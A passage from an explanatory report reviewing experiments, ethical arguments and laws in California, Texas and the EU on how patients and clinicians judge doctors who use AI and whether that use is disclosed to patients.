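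About a quarter of that gap comes from the group that read that Doctor M avoided AI, which viewed the doctor more favorably than the control group did. Compared with the control group alone, the doctor who used AI was at a disadvantage of about d = 0.7. This is the better estimate of the effect of mentioning AI, because most doctors do not announce that they avoid it. Still, the boost for avoiding AI is relevant to clinics, which could try to attract patients by promising not to use it.

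The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. ChatGPT is a general product that patients can use at home, so they might reasonably wonder why they need a doctor who consults it, or whether it is suitable for medical decisions. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the professionalism or judgement of a doctor who uses such a tool. Participants might have reacted differently to a program that a hospital had tested for one disease. They also knew nothing about Doctor M except that the doctor was average and used AI.

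The reaction was similar across age, sex, education and political party, although Chen and Cui had expected Republicans to be more averse. The similarity between men and women casts some doubt on the Dutch finding that only women penalised the doctor. The penalty was smaller among people who often used AI themselves. It seemed larger among people who said they knew a lot about AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

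Chen and Cui also estimated how much of the effect on seeking help was explained by trust. Trust in Doctor M as a professional accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and trust in Doctor M as a person for a little under half. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added. The larger share for professional trust suggests that doubts about competence mattered more than doubts about character. However, participants reported their trust and their intentions in the same short questionnaire, so people who had already decided against Doctor M may have given the doctor low ratings on every trust question.

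### What the AI does and when the doctor looks at it

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two German experiments that varied how the doctor worked with the AI, which neither of the previous two experiments described. Each participant read about four eye consultations: screening for diabetic eye disease, a detached retina, risk prediction from retinal images, and a glaucoma follow-up. The AI either only highlighted features in the images (descriptive support) or also suggested a diagnosis (diagnostic support). A third group read about a doctor without AI. The doctor always made the final decision.

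In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Only diagnostic support lowered trust significantly compared with no AI. Participants also found a doctor who used diagnostic support less trustworthy and less likely to consider their individual circumstances, the worry Longoni and colleagues had identified.

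In their written comments, many participants feared that the AI's suggestion would bias the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to form an opinion first. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in the second experiment, with 570 people. The doctor either looked at the AI's output together with the images or gave an assessment before seeing it.

| Doctor's use of AI | Trust in the decision | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
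|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, viewed with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive, viewed after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, viewed with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic, viewed after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

The penalty for diagnostic support disappeared when the doctor gave an assessment first. Descriptive support produced more trust in the decision than no AI. This difference was not significant in the first experiment, so the advantage needs another test, but the results show no sign of a general penalty for using AI.

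Asking doctors to make their own assessment before consulting the AI would take longer, which would reduce any time saved by using AI. It might also help only if patients know about it. In these scenarios the doctor stated the assessment before consulting the AI, so the patient had evidence of an independent judgement, which would be missing if a radiologist did the same out of the patient's sight.

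The penalty was weakest for patients' willingness to follow advice, the outcome that matters most to the benefit of AI. In the first experiment, willingness did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, it scored 5.38 for the least popular use of AI and 5.54 for no AI, which was also not a significant difference. In the earlier invented example, a more accurate tool lost its benefit only if the share of patients following advice fell from 70% to about 64%, and there is little sign of a fall that large in these experiments. But every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action, and most people may follow such advice even if they doubt how the doctor reached it. Patients might be less willing to accept an AI-supported decision to do nothing.

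The participants were also unlike most eye patients. Their average age was about 25, around 70% were women, and most were part-time students with jobs. In the first experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 95 of 625 respondents because they could not correctly say how the doctor had used AI, even though they had just read four descriptions. The results were largely similar when these people were included. Real patients may notice such details even less because they are thinking about their eyesight.

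### Choosing between visits that all involve AI

Bracic and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment that varied the performance and approval of medical AI. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ at random in several features, and researchers use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

The 3,000 respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a nearby medical facility photographs the rash and an AI program makes an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, for a total of 36,000 visits. In one pair, for example, the first visit might have a clinician present and an AI program that outperforms a specialist but lacks approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The second might have no clinician and an FDA-approved program that is about as good as a general practitioner.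 For each pair, respondents chose one visit and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect:

effect = share of visits chosen with the feature − share chosen without it

Respondents chose one visit from every pair, so they chose 50% of visits overall. A clinician's presence had an effect of 0.184, or 18.4 percentage points. If half of the visits included a clinician, respondents must have chosen about 59.2% of those and 40.8% of the rest, a relative increase of about 45% (59.2 ÷ 40.8 ≈ 1.45). Bracic and colleagues describe the effect as making people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, which is easy to misread as the relative increase.

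The computer set the other features at random, so they were on average the same for visits with and without a clinician and cannot explain the difference.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
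| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

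Bracic and colleagues' conclusion that performance mattered most depends on their baseline, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the presence of a clinician did. So a clinic with reasonably good AI might gain more acceptance by having a clinician in the room than by buying the best software.

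The results for approval suggest that institutional trust can help AI gain acceptance. Approval by the FDA and approval by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, had equal effects, and both had a larger effect than approval by the local hospital. Having a clinician had a larger effect than any of the three. The published effects are averages over all the other features, so they do not show whether several approvals together could make up for having no clinician, or whether a clinician matters less when the AI is excellent.

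Surprisingly, respondents were not significantly less likely to choose the AI when told it had learned from data on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than when told nothing about the data. Perhaps many people assume the data are unrepresentative unless told otherwise.

Bracic and colleagues point out that a preference for a clinician makes it harder to use AI where clinicians are scarce. But respondents were told only that a clinician would be present, not that it would be their own doctor or that the clinician would check the diagnosis. Some may have wanted a person to answer questions or treat the rash, so the 18.4 points measure more than a wish for someone to supervise the software.

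### How clinicians judge a colleague

A doctor's reputation among other clinicians could limit the use of AI even if patients did not mind it, because patients often find specialists through referrals. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American academic health system. The clinicians read about a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in all three versions, but the physician used no AI in the first, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision in the second, and used it only to verify the decision in the third.

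| Physician's use of generative AI | Clinical skills (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Patient's overall experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Main tool for the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

These are large differences. For clinical skills, the means and standard deviations give an effect size (d) of about 1.5 when AI was the main tool and 0.6 when it was a check. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making assessments more accurate, at 4.30 out of 7, and rated a version customised for their own institution at 4.96.

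One explanation is that participants gave the AI some of the credit for the recommendation. Nurek and Kostopoulou describe an earlier experiment in which students thought less of a doctor's correct decision if the doctor had followed a diagnostic aid, but were also more lenient when the aid was wrong and the patient came to harm. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which people who seek advice appear less competent. Seeking advice cannot be the whole explanation, though, if Shaffer and colleagues were right that asking a human colleague does not make a doctor seem less competent.

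A clinician who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid AI or to keep quiet about using it. Keeping quiet would protect the clinician's reputation without slowing adoption, but patients would be less likely to learn that AI was used. The experiment did not measure whether clinicians referred fewer patients to the physician. Its participants were volunteers from an email list of about 4,000 people, and 123 others started the survey but did not finish it. Clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The survey ran in August and September 2024, and most American physicians now use AI professionally, so the stigma may since have faded.

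### Why mentioning AI lowers ratings while good performance raises acceptance

The experiments seem to conflict. Mentioning AI made people think less of a doctor, yet people readily chose AI that performed well. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared and what they told participants.

| Experiment | Comparison | Information on how well the AI works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
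| Reis and colleagues | Doctor with AI or no mention of it | None | Ratings lower by a d of 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Chen and Cui | Doctor with AI or no mention of it | None | Intention to seek help lower by a d of about 0.7 |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Doctor with different kinds of AI support or none | None | Trust in the decision from 0.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher, out of 7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Colleague with generative AI or none | None | Clinical skills lower by a d of 0.6 or 1.5 |
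| Bracic and colleagues | Two visits, both with AI | Yes | Better AI and a clinician both preferred |

The conjoint experiment could not detect a penalty for AI, because every visit involved it. Suppose a respondent would give a visit 8 points with a clinician and 6 without, but takes 3 points off each because of AI. The scores fall to 5 and 3, but the respondent still prefers the visit with a clinician by 2 points, and could make the same choice while disliking both. The results show what makes AI more acceptable to people who will get it anyway, but not whether they would choose it over a doctor without AI.

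The lack of information about performance probably matters too. As with Pew's question about comfort, participants had to guess how the doctor used AI and how well it worked, and many seem to imagine a doctor who thinks less and lets the software decide. The German experiments support this explanation, because the penalty appeared when the AI suggested a diagnosis alongside the images but not when the doctor visibly made a judgement first. People seem to want evidence that a human is still thinking about their illness, which would also explain why a clinician's presence makes AI more acceptable.

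This explanation fits less well with the lower ratings for administrative AI, which leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Some people may have a bad impression of AI that affects how they see anyone associated with it. The drop in empathy ratings would make sense if they picture AI as cold.

An experiment could test these explanations together by adding facts to the advertisements. Some participants would read only that the doctor uses AI for diagnosis. Others would also read that the program finds more cancers than doctors do alone, that the doctor examines every scan before seeing its result, or both. If the penalty comes from missing information, these facts should remove most of it. If the penalty comes from a general dislike of AI, ratings should stay below those of a doctor who does not mention AI.

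### How far a fictional doctor resembles one's own

In all of these experiments, the doctors were strangers to the participants. Schaffernak and colleagues set the consultations in unfamiliar places, such as a new clinic, so that people's feelings about their own doctors would not affect the results. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it removes the relationship that the trust argument depends on.

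Learning that a doctor uses AI should usually change a patient's opinion less when she already knows a lot about the doctor. Suppose her opinion is the average of everything she knows about a doctor, with each piece of information scored from 1 to 5. If she knows two good things about a stranger, each scored 4, and then learns that the stranger uses AI, which she scores at 2, her opinion falls from 4 to about 3.3. If she has had 29 good experiences with her own doctor, each also scored 4, learning the same thing lowers her opinion only to about 3.9. The numbers are invented, and people do not average their impressions so neatly.

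The penalty could also be larger for a familiar doctor. A patient who values her doctor's personal judgement might feel let down to learn that software had suggested the diagnoses, while she would have no particular expectations of a stranger. A patient who already doubted her doctor might take AI use as confirmation.

The results therefore apply most directly to people choosing a new doctor. Real patients also consider distance, waiting times and what their insurance covers, so an earlier appointment might outweigh a drop of less than half a point in willingness to book. Patients who see whoever is on duty know little about the clinician, as the participants did, but they often have no choice.

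Experiments could better reflect real relationships if researchers asked people to fill in the five-item Wake Forest trust form about their own doctor. A random half would then imagine learning that this doctor uses a particular AI program, and everyone would say how likely they are to follow the doctor's next recommendation. If trust protects doctors from the penalty for using AI, the difference between the two halves should be smallest among people who trusted their doctor most at the start.

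## Telling patients that AI was used

In the experiments on doctors who use AI, the researchers told participants about the AI, but in a clinic somebody has to decide whether to tell the patient. In Pew's survey, 72% of American adults thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them. Several experiments found lower ratings for doctors who mentioned AI, so doctors may lose some trust by telling patients, though they may lose more if they don't and the patients find out.

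Well-meaning doctors can respond to this by hiding their use of AI. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians' reactions to an AI tool, describes one physician who obscured the tool's use because of a worry that it would make patients distrustful. All the physicians in the study thought that a loss of trust could harm patients' health.

### The same advice with a different label

Researchers can isolate the effect of disclosure by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this in two experiments. Participants read four online exchanges in which people asked about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group read that a physician had written the replies, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician and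 an AI had worked together. The third label was accurate for all the replies, because ChatGPT had drafted them and a physician had edited them.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Compared with the physician label, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28). The label naming both AI and a physician lowered them by about as much (0.26 and 0.29). The labels did not affect how easy participants found the replies to understand, so seeing the word "AI" did not lead them to lower every rating.

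The second experiment, with 1,230 people chosen to match the British population, found the same pattern. Both AI labels also lowered participants' stated willingness to follow the advice, by a d of at least 0.31. If actual behaviour shifted by that much, the share of patients following advice in the earlier invented example would fall from 70% to about 58%, below the 64% at which a more accurate tool lost its benefit.

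Actual behaviour may shift less than stated willingness, though. At the end of the experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the fictitious platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Of those who had seen the physician label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the joint label, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 410 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gap of a few percentage points, and people may save a link out of curiosity even if they would not rely on the service.

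The joint label's failure seems to conflict with Gallup's finding that people accept AI decisions if a clinician can overrule them. One difference is that the label described a physician revising an AI's draft. In the German eye experiments, the penalty for diagnostic AI disappeared only when the doctor gave an assessment first. People may see editing a draft as a weaker form of judgement than forming an opinion and then checking it.

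A more recent experiment suggests that the penalty had not faded by July 2025. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT. For advice on diet and chest discomfort, credibility averaged 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so describing the AI as trained on medical data did not make it more credible.

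The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency department with chest discomfort, averaged 3.46, while accurate advice that went against them averaged 3.12. Participants who were more sceptical about medicine, such as those who thought they understood their health better than most doctors or preferred home remedies, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18.

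### When AI writes the better reply

Label experiments don't test whether AI might write a better message than a busy doctor would. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, varied both the label and the real author. In late 2023, they surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. They asked each member to judge replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. A note beneath the scenario attributed the reply to a clinician or to AI, or there was no note.

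| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction, on a five-point scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI's text compared with physicians' text | +0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| AI label compared with no label | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| AI label compared with human label | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.05 |

People preferred the AI's text, and the label had no detectable effect on this preference. The preference was largest for feeling cared for, at 0.43 points. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain the preference. People were about as satisfied with messages labeled as written by a human as with unlabeled ones, so most people probably assume that a person wrote a message unless told otherwise.

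The two effects can be added because they did not noticeably interact. A clinic that replaced unlabelled human replies with labelled AI replies would gain 0.30 points from the text and lose 0.09 from the label, a net gain of about 0.21. In this experiment, the label removed about a third of the benefit of using AI. Even with the AI label, 78% of answers expressed satisfaction, compared with 81% without a label.

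Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, found a similar pattern for trust. They used questions from an online medical forum, each with an answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 American participants read one question and one answer, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 5.

| Real author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
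|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Believing that a physician had written an answer raised trust by 0.36 points, and having ChatGPT actually write it raised trust by 0.82 points. Each effect held regardless of the other, so the text mattered more than twice as much as the stated source. People most trusted answers that ChatGPT had written but that they believed came from a physician. A patient who receives an AI-drafted message under her doctor's name is in a similar situation.

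Both experiments may be biased in favor of AI. The forum physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and raters found their replies much more hurried than ChatGPT's. A doctor who knows the patient could mention her history or her last visit. Ruben and colleagues also excluded about a thousand people who failed their checks, including anyone who misremembered the stated author. The groups told that the author was a chatbot ended up half the size of the other two. If more people in those groups failed the checks, the people who remained may not be fully comparable across groups.

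The two experiments also did not measure trust in the doctor. Cavalier and colleagues asked about satisfaction, and Ruben and colleagues asked about trust in the answer. A patient could be pleased with a helpful message and still wonder why her doctor had not written it.

People still guess whether AI wrote something when it has no label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did no better than chance at telling AI's psychological advice from an expert's, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Their belief may have raised the ratings, or they may have assumed that good advice came from a person. As patients learn that doctors use AI, some may start to suspect that AI wrote messages their doctors wrote themselves.

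### Disclosure outside medicine, and being found out

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from jobs outside medicine. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), and in every one people put less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed using it fell by 20%.

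Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use damaged trust less than being exposed by someone else, such as a person who had run the work through an AI detector. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Disclosure also reduced trust among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but by a smaller amount.

Their explanation is that disclosure makes work seem less legitimate, meaning less like the way people think it should be done. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divide this loss of legitimacy into three doubts: that using AI is not normal practice, that the person is not committed to the work, and that the result does not reflect the person's own judgement. The doubt about commitment seems especially relevant to doctors, because Hall and colleagues counted caring about the patient's welfare as part of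 trust. If their explanation is right, the penalty may weaken where AI becomes normal, as it has for note-taking in American hospitals, but a patient could still see an AI-drafted message about her cancer as a lack of effort.

Whether secrecy preserves more trust than disclosure depends on how many patients find out. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's trust in a doctor falls by 2 points if the doctor discloses the use of AI and by 5 if the patient discovers it was hidden. Secrecy then preserves more trust on average if fewer than 40% of patients find out (2 ÷ 5). If each undisclosed message has a 2% chance of being discovered, about 40% of patients will have found out after 25 messages each (1 − 0.98²⁵). A doctor in an emergency department may never reach that point, while a family doctor could reach it within a few years. A newspaper report could also reveal a whole hospital's undisclosed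 use of AI in a day.

This calculation treats trust as something to maximise, whether or not the doctor deserves it. If patients trust a doctor only because they do not know how the doctor works, their trust is poorly calibrated, and losing some of it may be an improvement, unless the AI they distrust is improving their care.

### The Koko case

The best-known example of people learning that AI was used in emotional support comes from Koko, an online service where people anonymously send one another supportive messages. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to help support about 4,000 people. The AI drafted replies that human helpers could use. Morris reported that recipients rated messages written with AI significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and that response times halved. Koko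 still withdrew the feature. Morris explained that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their consent. Morris replied that nobody had talked to GPT-3 without knowing it, that helpers had chosen whether to use it, and that everyone had known about the feature while it was running. His reply is hard to reconcile with the account that people changed their minds after learning about the AI. If everyone knew from the start, it is unclear who those people were.

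Morris gave no ratings from before and after people learned about the AI, so the case does not measure the effect of finding out. It does show that a company may be accused of deceit if it explains an experiment publicly only after it has finished, even if it told its users at the time.

The patient who discovered that "Jennifer" at her clinic was a chatbot was uncomfortable, and Campos and colleagues ask whether such discomfort comes from being misled or from having formed a relationship with something that is not human. An honest label at the start would keep patients from being misled but would not necessarily stop them from forming such a relationship. An experiment could separate the two causes by telling one group about the chatbot at the start, telling a second after a week of friendly messages, and telling a third that Jennifer was a person using AI drafts.

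### Why explaining the use of AI can raise trust

One medical experiment appears to contradict all this. Bansal, Matta and Diaz-Ordonez (2025), in *In AI We Trust (or Don't)*, found that transparency significantly affected trust and that the AI's perceived accuracy mattered less. They surveyed 655 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They presented the work at a conference in May 2025, and Ohio University publicised it a year later. Semancik (2026), in *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship*, reports that greater transparency raised trust in both the primary care provider and the provider's AI.

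The studies made different comparisons, which largely resolves the contradiction. By transparency, Bansal meant a doctor's openness about how the clinic uses AI, such as discussing how far the doctor relies on it for a diagnosis. The team's published plan, *Understanding the Impact of AI Transparency in Healthcare Settings on Patient Satisfaction* (Bansal, Matta and Diaz-Ordonez, 2024), combined high or low transparency with high or low reliance on AI, so it compared doctors who all used AI but differed in how open they were about it. The label experiments compared people who knew about AI with people who did not.

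Both results can be true. Suppose patients would rate their trust in a doctor at 4.0 out of 5 if they didn't know the doctor used AI, 3.5 if they knew but got no explanation, and 3.8 if the doctor explained how it was used. An experiment comparing the second and third conditions would show that transparency raises trust by 0.3 points, while one comparing the first and third would show that disclosure lowers it by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a doctor whose patients already know about the AI may have much to gain from explaining it.

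Less accurate AI seemed to increase trust, perhaps because people assumed that a human would supervise it more closely. Bansal suggested to Semancik that people fear doctors will hand their judgement over to very accurate AI, but warned against concluding that accuracy doesn't matter. Accuracy had the largest effect in the conjoint experiment by Bracic and colleagues, where respondents could compare two AI programs side by side. People who read about only one doctor can't make that comparison and may pay more attention to how the doctor behaves.

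### What to say, when, and who should say it

A clinic that decides to tell patients still has several choices to make, and researchers have tested the wording far more than the rest.

In a study by Cavalier and colleagues, 893 participants ranked five disclosures. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It names the doctor as the author and avoids the term "AI". This wording is fair if the doctor substantially rewrote the draft, but misleading if the doctor approved it after a glance. The ranking shows which wording people liked, but Cavalier and colleagues did not test whether it reduced the loss of satisfaction.

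Softer wording may not help much. Schilke and Reimann tested disclosures saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it, and trust still fell. The amount of detail may matter more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, only detailed disclosures lowered trust, yet most readers preferred them to brief ones. A full explanation might likewise lower patients' trust in a message, even if they had asked for one.

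Disclosure can also remove suspicion. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which readers of research abstracts speculated about the author without a disclosure and trusted the text more with one. Researchers who read such abstracts probably expect colleagues to use AI, while patients who do not yet expect their doctors to use it have less suspicion for disclosure to remove.

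There is little evidence on when to tell patients that AI was used. In the label experiments, people learned the supposed source before they gave their ratings, so the results do not show whether it is better to tell patients at registration, during the visit or with each result. A notice at registration is easy to provide, but patients can easily forget it. They are less likely to miss a notice on every message, but it reminds them of the AI each time, and they may eventually stop reading it.

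Schilke and Reimann's results on exposure suggest that the person who used the AI should be the one to tell the patient. Patients may also want that person to explain the AI. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, participants saw prototype labels describing an AI tool's accuracy and limitations, and some expected their clinicians to talk them through the information. In the American experiment on AI and specialist clinics, participants were more likely to choose the AI when a primary care doctor explained that it was more accurate. No similar experiment compares the same disclosure from a doctor, a nurse and a printed notice.

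That experiment also comes closest to testing the effect of telling patients about a benefit, but it combined the benefit with the doctor's authority. Reis and colleagues suggest telling patients that the AI takes their personal details into account. They also cite a study in which assuring people that humans would keep control of the decision increased their trust in a human and AI working together. A clinic can give either assurance only if it is true. Telling patients that AI gives the doctor more time for them, for instance, would backfire if their appointments stayed the same length.

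Surveys and interviews show support for a right to refuse AI, but hardly any experiments have tested the effect of offering one. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 thought patients should be informed and able to consent, and some proposed a way to opt in or out. Offering a choice might reassure patients by showing that the doctor has nothing to hide, or alarm them because people usually associate consent with risk. Researchers could observe which happens in clinics that ask patients to consent to ambient scribes.

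### Whether doctors ought to tell patients

Many ethicists think doctors should disclose their use of AI out of respect for autonomy, the patient's right to make her own decisions about her care. On this view, they should disclose it even if doing so lowers her satisfaction. Cavalier and colleagues argue that the source of medical information is relevant to patients, and that hiding it would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians.

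*How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* gives a case where the argument is persuasive. Suppose a program recommends treatment partly on the basis of hospital costs, and the doctor accepts the recommendation without question. The patient would think she was hearing what was best for her. Knowing that the doctor had used AI would not correct this unless she also knew that the program considered costs.

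Cavalier and colleagues discuss a related objection from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. She argues that telling patients only that AI was used means little to them, but explaining its technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm them. Five of the 18 radiologists saw no need to tell patients if a radiologist reviews the results, since patients are not told about the other software that processes their scans.

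Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu take a middle position in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (JAMA, 2025), arguing that the duty to tell patients should depend on how much harm an error could do and on whether patients could act on the information. For example, a patient who learns that a chatbot will conduct her therapy can ask for a human therapist, but learning that the hospital uses AI to predict which beds will become free gives her no useful decision to make.

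This approach would spare patients a long list of notices, but it gives hospitals a good deal of discretion. Whether patients can act on the information depends partly on whether the hospital offers an alternative, so a hospital that lets no one opt out of a risk program could claim there is no point in mentioning it. A dangerous tool that patients cannot avoid needs closer supervision by the hospital or regulator, whether or not the hospital tells patients about it.

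Hatherley goes further in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* and rejects a general duty to disclose. Hatherley finds four arguments for the duty unconvincing: that AI carries risks, that patients have rights regarding its use, that the information is material to their decisions, and that their autonomy requires it. Hatherley also argues that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping those responsible for a badly used system avoid blame. For example, a hospital could respond to a complaint about a faulty program by pointing out that the patient had received a notice.

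Hatherley's warning about blame is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for testing a tool. It is a weaker reason not to tell patients, because the law can require a notice and still hold the hospital responsible. The argument against routine disclosure is also stronger for background tools than for messages. Not mentioning a scan-reading program leaves out information, but signing an AI-drafted message gives the impression that the doctor wrote it. Cavalier and colleagues' results suggest that most patients would think so.

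Cavalier and colleagues consider letting each patient choose how much to be told about the use of AI. This would suit both the man in Liège who compared his doctor to a plumber and the patients there who wanted to know. They call it ethically reasonable but difficult in practice, since the clinic would have to record each preference and apply it to every tool.

### What the law requires

California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce communications about a patient's clinical information. Each communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with instructions for reaching a human. Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) explains that the disclaimer goes at the start of an email or audio message and stays on display throughout an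 online chat.

The exemptions are broad. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) notes that the duty applies only to clinical information, so it leaves out messages about appointments or bills. More importantly, the law firm BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that a communication needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. This exempts the AI-drafted replies that doctors check before sending, which much of the research on disclosure examines. The law gives clinics a reason to have a person check each message, but a hurried check may qualify for the exemption, and the patient will not know that AI was involved.

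Texas took a different approach in two acts passed in 2025. Since September 1, 2025, Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, to disclose this to patients and to review the records that AI creates (Pierce, in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*). Texas therefore requires human review as well as disclosure, whereas in California human review removes the duty to disclose. The disclosure can be spoken or written, according to Hendershot Cowart's *New Texas laws require AI disclosure*. Violations can bring fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licences, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

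House Bill 149, in force since January 1, 2026, requires health care providers to tell patients or their representatives about AI by the time they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the duty applies even when the use of AI is obvious. It is less clear whether the duty covers tools that work in the background, because the required notice is that a person is interacting with AI. Neither Texas act requires providers to get the patient's consent before using AI.

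The European Union's AI Act has no general requirement to tell patients that AI was used. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites Article 50 of the act as an example of disclosure that could help people calibrate their trust. Since August 2, 2026, that article has required companies to design chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated text in a form that computers can detect, but a patient reading a message would not see the mark.

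A separate duty covers some systems that the act classes as high-risk. Organisations that use them to make or support decisions about people will have to inform those people. In health care, this includes systems for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public health services. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed this duty to December 2, 2027. AI in medical devices, such as programs that read scans, comes under a different part of the high-risk rules, which will apply from August 2, 2028. The duty to inform people does not cover AI in these devices, although national laws on consent may.

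The 58-year-old woman in the earlier example would therefore learn different things about the use of AI depending on where she was treated. The table covers only these laws, and other rules, such as those on recording conversations, may also apply.

| Tool | California AB 3030 | Texas acts of 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot she used at home | No duty | No duty | She must be able to tell it is AI |
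| Ambient scribe | No duty | Unclear | Probably no duty |
| Program that estimated her heart failure risk | No duty | Doctor must tell her | No duty if it is a medical device |
| AI-drafted message that her doctor reviewed | Exempt | Unclear | No visible label required |

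## What happens where AI is already in use

Most American hospitals already use several of these tools, so researchers can observe what patients do about them instead of asking people to imagine it. Hospitals may have adopted the tools quickly because patients' trust does not limit adoption, or because patients did not know about the AI and a doctor stayed in charge of it. If the second explanation is right, adoption should get harder when patients know about a tool, and harder still when no doctor checks its work.

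AI-drafted messages do not help to choose between these interpretations, because many recipients did not know AI was involved. Nor does the large breast screening trial that Topol cites, because radiologists worked with the AI. A screening service could learn more by offering women the option of having their scans read by software alone and counting how many accept.

Ambient scribes, consumer chatbots and a prescription service in Utah are more informative about trust because patients generally know that all three use AI. Chatbots also give patients answers that no doctor checks.

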